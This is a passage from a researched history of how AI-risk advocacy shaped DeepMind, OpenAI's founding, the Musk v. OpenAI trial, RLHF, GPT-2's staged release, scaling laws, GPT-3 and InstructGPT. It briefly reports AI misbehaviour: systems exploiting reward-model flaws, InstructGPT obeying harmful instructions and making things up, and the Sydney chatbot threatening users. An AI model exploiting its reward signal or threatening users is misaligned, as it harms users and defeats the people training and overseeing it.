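The outreach helped start DeepMind, through Thiel's money and Legg's belief that the first powerful AGI should come from people who worried about it. Hassabis would very likely have tried to build AGI anyway, so the outreach brought the attempt forward. There is a strong case that the outreach also influenced DeepMind's decision to hire a safety team years before anyone outside demanded one. It is hard to see who would have built that team in 2016 if Legg had not.

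The team has survived the sale, the merger and the race with OpenAI, and its testing has become a regular part of releasing a model. Neither required Google to give up any authority. The oversight board, the ban on military work and the plan for independence would each have limited what Google could do with DeepMind, and all three are gone. A Google DeepMind researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can take the case to an AGI safety council that Legg leads, but the executives who would have to stop the release answer to Pichai.

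## How fear of AI helped to start OpenAI

OpenAI opened in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, largely in response to DeepMind. Its leading founders were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups; Greg Brockman, who had recently left as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent researcher at Google. They debated their plans by email, and much of that correspondence became public after Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, so their motives are better documented than those of DeepMind's founders.

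### What each founder had met

Musk's worry about AI came from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, the two met in 2012, and Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that a hostile AI could follow the colonists. Musk put about $5 million into DeepMind, partly to keep watch on it. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

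Musk testified in court that his concerns crystallised in 2015, when Larry Page of Google predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports his further testimony that Page thought the end of humanity would be fine so long as AI survived. The physicist Max Tegmark heard the two men argue about this at a party and described it in a 2017 book, so Musk did not invent the quarrel for the trial. Isaacson places it in 2013, though both dates are after Hassabis's warning. The quarrel therefore cannot have created Musk's fear, but it helps to explain why that fear focused on Google.

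Altman's blog posts about AI changed within a year. In February 2014 he described AI as a neglected technology that might finally work, and said little about danger. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued, as the network did, that a machine need not hate people to wipe them out. He recommended *Superintelligence*, which had come out between the two posts, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a follow-up he asked governments to regulate the technology, and thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

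Brockman ran a reading group on LessWrong essays at Stripe, so he knew their arguments years before he had an AI lab where he could apply them. The reading group is evidence that he encountered those arguments, but of little else. In his 2016 account of how he came to OpenAI, he traced his interest in AI to a paper by the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

The influence of early outreach is hardest to judge in Sutskever's case. He had trained under Geoffrey Hinton and wanted to build thinking machines. He left no early comments on the network's websites, but he did go to a conference in Puerto Rico.

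### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held the meeting in San Juan in the first days of January 2015 and kept journalists out. Tegmark, Tallinn, Krakovna and others had founded the institute the year before. The organisers' caption to the group photograph lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Hanson and Vinge from the outreach side, and academics such as Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. All three founders of DeepMind came, as did Musk, Sutskever and Paul Christiano, who later led safety research at OpenAI. Altman and Brockman are not listed in the caption.

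The participants produced an open letter, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the founders of DeepMind. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research questions attached. It was easy to sign because it didn't mention extinction or ask any company to slow down. Musk's $10 million went to the institute within days, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million from him and another donor to 37 research projects.

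This was a success for people trying to make AI safety respectable. Yudkowsky later described a nascent spirit of cooperation in the field at that time, and in 2021 he blamed the launch of OpenAI for destroying it. He may be overstating how strong that spirit was. DeepMind belonged to Google, Musk distrusted Google, and a letter about research questions could not settle who would control what the research produced. Within a year, two of the guests had started OpenAI, which would compete with three of the other guests.

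### The case for one more lab

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the researchers. "Probably worth a conversation," Musk replied. (Eleven years later Musk testified, in Dawn's report, "I came up with the idea". The email makes that doubtful.)

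By June Altman had a fuller plan, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises from the trial exhibits. The lab would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

Spelled out, the case for starting the lab needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever the founders do.
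2. The result depends on who builds it first.
3. Google is the wrong builder.
4. A new lab could catch up with Google.
5. A new lab would not make the contest itself more dangerous.

The claim of inevitability had more support in the long run than in the short run. Google and Facebook had commercial reasons to improve their models, and no government was about to stop them. But in 2015 DeepMind was the only well-funded organisation openly trying to build AGI, and Altman thought he could recruit many of the world's "top ~50" researchers. A field that depends on a few dozen people is easier to slow than a mature industry. Altman also proposed holding back a public letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way. The argument assumes that AGI would arrive about as soon without OpenAI as with it, and the founders offered nothing to support this.

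Whether it matters who builds advanced AI depends on the danger. If nobody knows how to give a machine safe goals, a kind owner is no protection. Brockman made this point to Musk in January 2018, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A careful builder would still help by spending longer on the problem or by declining to finish. But most of the founders' emails are about the danger of a rival controlling AI. Musk complained in February 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. The outreach had warned mainly of a machine that nobody could control, but these men were at least as afraid of one controlled by a rival.

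OpenAI's founders had an unfair picture of DeepMind. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an oversight board, and Legg had been worrying about AGI in print since 2008. In January 2016 Hassabis lectured Musk about safety in an email, which Internal Tech Emails (2026) published with Hassabis's name restored. He warned that giving AI away was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, dismissed most of what OpenAI's founders had written about the lab as "absolute rubbish" and complained that Musk had abused its openness, The Decoder (2024) reported. De Freitas was defending old colleagues, but the better case against DeepMind in 2015 still concerned its owner. OpenAI's founders were right to doubt that Hassabis's good intentions would be enough, because Google never gave the lab its independence.

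They were right that OpenAI could catch up with Google, and Musk was wrong to doubt it. In December 2018 he put the chance that OpenAI would be relevant compared with Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." Four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google panicked. Catching up took a great deal of money, more than any donor was offering.

The weakest premise is that another lab would not make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013, presents a mathematical model in which each team chooses how much caution to give up for speed. In the model, adding teams could make disaster more likely, and so could enmity between them. OpenAI added another team and considerably more enmity. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers",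 and he raised their pay. Two months later Musk wanted to pay "whatever it takes". By early 2018 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, was telling him that slowing Hassabis down was the only clearly good action she could see.

The founders' public answer to the problem was openness. Brockman explained in 2016 that if many people had AI of about equal power, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Hassabis had sent Musk a post criticizing this approach from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the rationalist community. The post argues that in a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, no balance of power would have time to form, and publishing the design would help whoever was least careful. Sutskever largely accepted the point. When the lab was three weeks old, he told his colleagues that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came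 closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find money, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

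By then Yudkowsky was saying publicly that companies like OpenAI were likely to kill everyone. Thanking him for speeding them up was a taunt as well as a tribute, and it made his objections look self-defeating, which is a reason to discount Altman's remark. But unlike most people who say this kind of thing, Altman took part in the decision he was describing, and what he wrote about DeepMind is true, since Yudkowsky did introduce its founders to Thiel.

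The documents from 2015 fit a looser version of the claim. Altman recommended Bostrom that year, and the published founding emails are about Google, Page and Hassabis. Yudkowsky could still have had an influence through Bostrom's book, which draws heavily on his ideas, or through MIRI's director, who read Altman's drafts. There could also have been an influence without persuasion, since Google might have had no AGI lab for OpenAI to oppose if DeepMind had not found its first investor. "Critical" seems too strong for Yudkowsky himself but about right for the whole network he belonged to.

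### What the worry left in writing

The founders' early drafts included a separate safety board, which seems never to have been created. Exhibits listed by The Verge show that in October 2015 Altman proposed a "Safety Board", starting with himself and Musk, as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and to refer to the rule in researchers' contracts. This plan was close to the independent check that the IAEA's experts looked for.

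Fear of AI was one reason OpenAI began as a nonprofit, since a lab that owes nothing to investors can wait. Its articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, state that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Musk wavered over this structure. On 20 November he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would "probably" be better, and later that month he wanted a pure charity. A year later, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been a mistake because the "Sense of urgency is not as high", though the IAEA's experts would have considered lower urgency an advantage.

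Computing costs strained OpenAI's nonprofit structure. In July 2017 Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and estimated, in an email that OpenAI has published, that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". The founders discussed a for-profit company, and one draft of its shareholdings gave Musk 51.2 per cent and each of the other three 11 per cent. Brockman and Sutskever objected, writing to Musk that the structure would let him become the dictator they had all feared Hassabis would be. Musk had been withholding his quarterly donation of $5 million since August. He left the board in February 2018 but kept making smaller monthly payments until 2020.

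Money from the outreach network was also a factor in the dispute. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to do the most good. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That September, Zilis reported that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give considerably more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Karnofsky had made no firm promise, and donations on that scale would not have paid for what Sutskever had in mind.

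OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018. The outreach influenced it more than it influenced anything else the founders signed. The Charter states a concern that late-stage development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", the kind of race that Armstrong's model describes. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. This would typically apply once the project had a "better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

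Few companies have promised anything like this. But OpenAI alone decides which rivals are value-aligned, and the details were to be worked out case by case. Its founders had also spent three years describing the most likely candidate as a would-be tyrant. The same document states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gives it a constant reason to keep competing. At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he expected AGI "as soon as next year", according to Local News Matters. If he is right, some developer should be close to meeting the conditions of the promise, yet OpenAI has not publicly offered to stop competing with anyone.

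In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. After further reorganisations, the nonprofit foundation held about 27 per cent of the shares by the time of the trial, slightly more than the employees did, as *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations to a charity and then turning the charity into a business. He had given $38 million, well short of the $1 billion in funding he wanted OpenAI to announce in 2015, when he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo the for-profit structure, Fortune (2026) reported.

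The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Both sides appealed to fear. Musk argued that AI would stay safe only if the people controlling it were not trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that his own lab, xAI, is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had not wanted any single person to control AGI, and describes Musk's demand for control. Altman also defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what an expert could say to the jury about extinction, and told Musk's lawyers that "it's ironic that your client, despite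 these risks, is creating a company" in the same field.

On 18 May, after two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's main early corporate investor, also failed. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the accusations themselves. Musk announced an appeal. No court has therefore decided whether the founders broke a promise, and the trial is useful as evidence mostly for the documents it made public.

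### Ambition, talent and Google

Some of those documents are about money. In August 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" By 2026 his OpenAI stake was worth close to $30 billion. In September 2017, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the thought of a financial return had driven their decisions. They compared this failing to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't believe they will ever build AGI.

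Greed does not explain OpenAI's founding in 2015 well, however. OpenAI had no shares for anyone to own. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year and raised this by $100,000 just after the launch, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

The wish to build something great with good colleagues explains more. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and the mission was his best offer to people whom Google could outbid. In 2018 Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and he used the same phrase in his testimony about OpenAI's advantage over DeepMind. Whether the founders were frightened hardly mattered for recruiting, as long as the recruits liked the cause. Sutskever, who agreed to leave Google, wavered and then agreed again, may have wanted mostly to build AGI with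 people he admired.

The argument for building AGI first makes fear and ambition hard to separate, because people who believe AGI will decide the future, and who trust themselves more than their competitors, have a selfless-sounding reason to want to be in charge. The two motives can be distinguished only when they conflict. Musk withheld his quarterly donations in 2017 while the founders were arguing over control, even though he still thought Google had to be stopped. Altman wrote in 2018 that he did not plan to take equity, which is evidence against greed but not against ambition. Brockman and Sutskever had offered to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if Musk would stay on safer terms.

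Private remarks suggest that the fear was more than a recruiting line. In November 2015, Musk explained to Altman in a private message why he would take time from Tesla and SpaceX. He wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief".

### Verdict on the four links

All four founders had encountered the arguments about AI's dangers by January 2015. Musk and Altman left stronger written evidence that they believed those arguments than Legg did before he started DeepMind. There is less evidence for Brockman in 2015, and the evidence for Sutskever is mostly his name in a photo caption.

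The decision to start OpenAI also passes the test. Without the outreach, Altman might well have started an AI lab anyway, since he was interested in AI before he feared it, and Sutskever and Brockman would have been glad to join. But Musk would have had much less reason to fund it, and it is hard to see why anybody would have made it a nonprofit. The outreach did influence the founders, but in a way that pushed towards a faster race. They took from it the belief that AGI was coming and was dangerous, and concluded for themselves that they should be the ones to build it.

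OpenAI's practices support the claim less strongly. OpenAI had a safety team by the end of 2016, according to its tax return for that year. In January 2018, when the company was considering raising money by selling digital tokens, Altman consulted some of that team, passed their "concerns" to Musk and said he wanted the whole staff to give their views early. OpenAI dropped the idea, though Musk opposed it because he feared for the company's reputation, and Brockman no longer favored it either. This is how people raise worries in a good safety culture. But the second key was gone before the lab opened, and OpenAI is the only judge of its own promise to stop competing.

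## GPT-3 and human feedback, safety researchers' work that also sped AI up

Several of OpenAI's early safety researchers had accepted the outreach's warnings and wanted to work alongside the people building AI systems. Dario Amodei came from Google in 2016, soon after leading the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Paul Christiano, who had been at the Puerto Rico conference, joined full-time in 2017. Over the next few years, their teams worked out how to train models on human judgements, measured how much language models improve with size, and built GPT-3. ChatGPT depended on all of this work, and people who share the researchers' fears still argue about whether the researchers should have done it.

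### Training by comparison

A system trained by reinforcement learning pursues whatever reward its programmers specify, and for many tasks nobody can specify the right one. A formula for a well-scrambled egg would leave something out, so a robot could score highly while ruining the egg. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's paperclip problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites his book when introducing the problem. The paper's solution was to have people judge the system's behaviour instead. Leike, Legg and a third author worked at DeepMind, so safety researchers at OpenAI and its rival DeepMind were collaborating a year and a half after OpenAI opened.

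The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs in a loop.

1. The system tries things, and the software picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

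The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. If one output leads by a point, its predicted chance of being preferred is about 73 per cent. Chess ratings work similarly. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

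This saved a lot of human time, because people judged less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour and the reward model scored the rest. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a formula. The researchers also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the system would exploit flaws in the reward model. They had reduced, but not removed, the problem they started with, which was a machine pursuing an imperfect score. They were also open about the commercial side, writing in their introduction that overcoming the limitation would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning.

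Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that he saw the method as a first step towards harder schemes, in which AI systems would help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. He thought language was the most important place to try it. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype on existing language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year and hoped to train AI systems by having them debate each other, started a larger team in 2018. The team got human feedback working on language models in 2019, by which time the models were much better.

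### GPT-2 and the staged release

Radford was largely responsible for the better models, which he developed through a separate line of work. In 2018 he built GPT-1 by training a transformer, a network design Google researchers had published the year before, to predict the next word of a text. A commenter on Christiano's post says this work had "no relationship to alignment". Sutskever supported it because he had long expected larger networks to keep improving.

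In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that his team needed a stronger language model, one good enough for a real conversation about human values. He and Radford worked together to build GPT-2. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during those nine months. OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. Its staff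 also monitored forums where people organise disinformation. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, little sign that the people discussing it had the skill to do it, and no large-scale misuse. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion.

The outreach had some part in this. Miles Brundage, the second author, had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, and Sutskever had thought from the start that OpenAI should become less open over time. No law or accident had forced OpenAI to wait. Other groups imitated OpenAI. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Grover, a similar model, in steps, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its own models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar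 model, partly to show that they could build one.

Withholding a model works only until somebody else builds one, which took the Brown students a few months. Models can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days into its staged release. The partners' independence was also in doubt, since testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board choose the testers, which would make the practice more like the nuclear industry's independent checks.

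OpenAI kept the GPT-3 model private and, from June 2020, gave customers access over the internet, at first through a waiting list. This let it watch for abuse and cut people off, but it also brought in money. From then on, OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the model private as well as caution, so the practice is no longer much evidence of its values.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were measuring how language models improve with size. Kaplan was a physicist whom Amodei had known since graduate school, and Amodei guided the project. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Given enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number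 of parameters N in a simple way:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

N_c is a constant. Doubling the model's size reliably lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16 per cent. Similar curves held for data and computing power, some across more than seven orders of magnitude, while the shape of the network had little effect.

The paper also gives a rule for spending a larger budget. Model size should grow as computing power to the power 0.73, and data only to the power 0.27. A lab with ten times the computing power should therefore build a model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to large models such as GPT-3. (DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the rule gave too little weight to data.)

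The curves made it easier to predict how well a giant model would perform, so paying for one was less of a gamble. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued for smaller steps. Amodei applied the argument for founding OpenAI to a single model. He said OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then delay the model's release, so that it would have a lead over less careful developers.

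GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. On one set of trivia questions it got 64.3 per cent right without examples and 71.2 per cent with them, and the second score matched the best specialised systems. It still did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

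*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists who did what, which makes it unusually easy to see how much of the work came from people worried about AI. Amodei "designed and led the research". Tom Brown, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, helped to build and train the model. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used the scaling laws to guide its design. All four soon left to found Anthropic, along with Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark, who had led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts. The acknowledgements thank Irving and Christiano for early discussions of scaling. Outside the safety group, the list credits Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in a prompt, and Sutskever with advocating scale early. Kaplan and McCandlish are harder to classify, because their papers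 from this period are about performance and contain little about danger.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which was often unhelpful. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more story assignments. OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this with the 2017 method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

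They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. The contractors also ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on the reward model, and called the result InstructGPT.

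Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model was better at following instructions, though it had no more knowledge than the large one. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

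The final training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This mattered to them for safety because developers may skip any precaution that makes a model worse or much more expensive. But a cheap way to make a product people greatly prefer will also attract investors. The safety gains were also uneven. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when told to be offensive, it was much more offensive than GPT-3. The researchers acknowledged that they were not yet facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, citing Bostrom on those problems.

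In November 2022 a team led by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, applied the method to conversation and released the result, ChatGPT, on a free website. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, according to a UBS study quoted in the discussion under Christiano's post.

### Ellen's charge

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, argued in 2025 that Amodei and his circle had acted as "moderate accelerationists". He was describing the effect of their work, and he accepts that they were worried. His criticism begins with GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extends to what they did later at Anthropic. He rejects the main reasons they and their allies gave for building the two models.

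One argument was that somebody else would soon have done the same. Ellen replies that nobody else was ready to. He points out, citing Hao's book, that after GPT-3 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited until ChatGPT came out.

Another argument was that a lead would allow time for safety work. That required OpenAI to keep its methods private and delay selling the model, but it published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and opened access to customers in June.

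The remaining reason is "hardware overhang". If labs hold back while chips keep improving, the argument goes, someone will eventually use all that hardware at once, and AI will advance in a dangerous jump. Ellen answers that training giant models raises demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them and the overhang returns. This seems right, but nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

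Ellen calls his essay a one-sided case and says that Radford, Sutskever and Altman pushed in the same direction. His most uncomfortable comparison is between Amodei's group and Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI industry who had little to do with the outreach network. Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper about whether language models had become too big. Amodei's group had read the warnings about superintelligence and was making the models bigger.

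### Christiano's defence

Christiano had defended the work on human feedback on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued mainly that researchers learn little about how a method fails until someone builds it. More ambitious proposals, such as Irving's debates, use the same parts. He also thought human feedback mattered little to the companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thought the companies would have adopted it anyway once it did matter.

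In a footnote added later, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess about how much his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI. He thinks it may have put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, though not the top ten. He also thinks he accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his share of the work, and the teams had dozens of members.

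Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the chief critic in the replies. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and that human feedback deserved at least half the credit. No other lab building advanced models had set up the method, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks and gave most of the credit to the free website and the chat format, which made the public aware of progress it had missed.

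Much of this depends on whether imitation alone would have produced a chatbot that a company dared to release. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened users in February 2023, which he believed Microsoft had trained without human feedback. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The InstructGPT results give Habryka some support, because raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline trained only by imitation about 73 per cent of the time. Human feedback therefore made a better product, but a worse chatbot on a free website might still have caused a sensation.

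Another objection to Christiano was that if others would have developed the method anyway, its safety benefits would also have come without him. He answered that doing things sooner matters, which is right, but it also applies to the harm.

In the same exchange he conceded that the big argument for a negative impact "comes from safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", and he did not think it came from human feedback. Safety-motivated people helped train GPT-3, so his estimate of a few days does not answer the larger part of Ellen's charge.

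### How many months the work saved

Other companies were building increasingly large models before GPT-3. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" after the success of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. In 2019, Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters and Google trained one with 11 billion. Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020. The largest language models had grown about elevenfold in the year since GPT-2. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around January 2021, eight months after OpenAI did.

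Eight months is probably too low. The trend starts with GPT-2, which Amodei's team helped to build, and each step cost far more than the last. Other companies also had access to the main idea. Researchers at Baidu had found similar scaling curves in 2017, but Baidu did not build a GPT-3. OpenAI differed in being willing to commit a supercomputer on the strength of the curves. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop held after GPT-3's release where experts found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, which suggests that OpenAI's willingness was rare.

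Safety researchers also took the idea to a competitor. Hao reports that Irving moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them.

Even without Amodei's group, OpenAI would still have had Sutskever, Radford and an impatient Altman. They would probably have built something like GPT-3, perhaps in the smaller steps that some of the staff wanted. Ellen guesses that OpenAI as a whole brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but that is too high an estimate for one group within it. Without the group, a delay of six months to two years seems more likely for GPT-3. Human feedback would plausibly have been delayed by a few weeks or months, because academics had been training systems on human preferences since at least 2011 and Schulman could have developed it himself.

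### Belief, decision and habit

It is well documented that Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei had contact with early AI safety advocates and came to share their concerns. Those beliefs led them to develop human feedback. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, before he worked at OpenAI and years before the company had anything to sell. GPT-3 is a weaker example of the advocates' influence, because fear about AI gave Amodei a reason to hurry, but others at OpenAI wanted a giant model for other reasons.

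Human feedback has lasted and spread through the industry. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes a family of newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But human feedback is a way of making products, and companies would want it even if they had never heard of Bostrom. It gives nobody at a lab the right to object to a launch. The staged release was closer to a safety culture, because it made a habit of waiting while someone checked for harm. OpenAI kept to it for nine months with GPT-2, which earned no money. GPT-3 had customers, and Amodei, who had wanted to hold the model back, was overruled within weeks.

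## OpenAI's safety teams and the board that fired its chief executive

Amodei lost the argument over releasing GPT-3 because, as head of research, he had no veto. In 2017 the outreach network gained a seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which did have a veto. In 2023 two directors with ties to the network voted with two others to dismiss the chief executive.

### Open Philanthropy's seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder that Holden Karnofsky ran, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked for help with safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

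Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the money was the lesser part of the deal and that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI capable of transforming the world arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. Since nobody could plan in detail that far ahead, it thought it better to be close to the people who would make the decisions. Karnofsky meant to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

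The announcement also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Those ties would help a director learn what was happening in the lab, but were less helpful for judging impartially whether it deserved $30 million.

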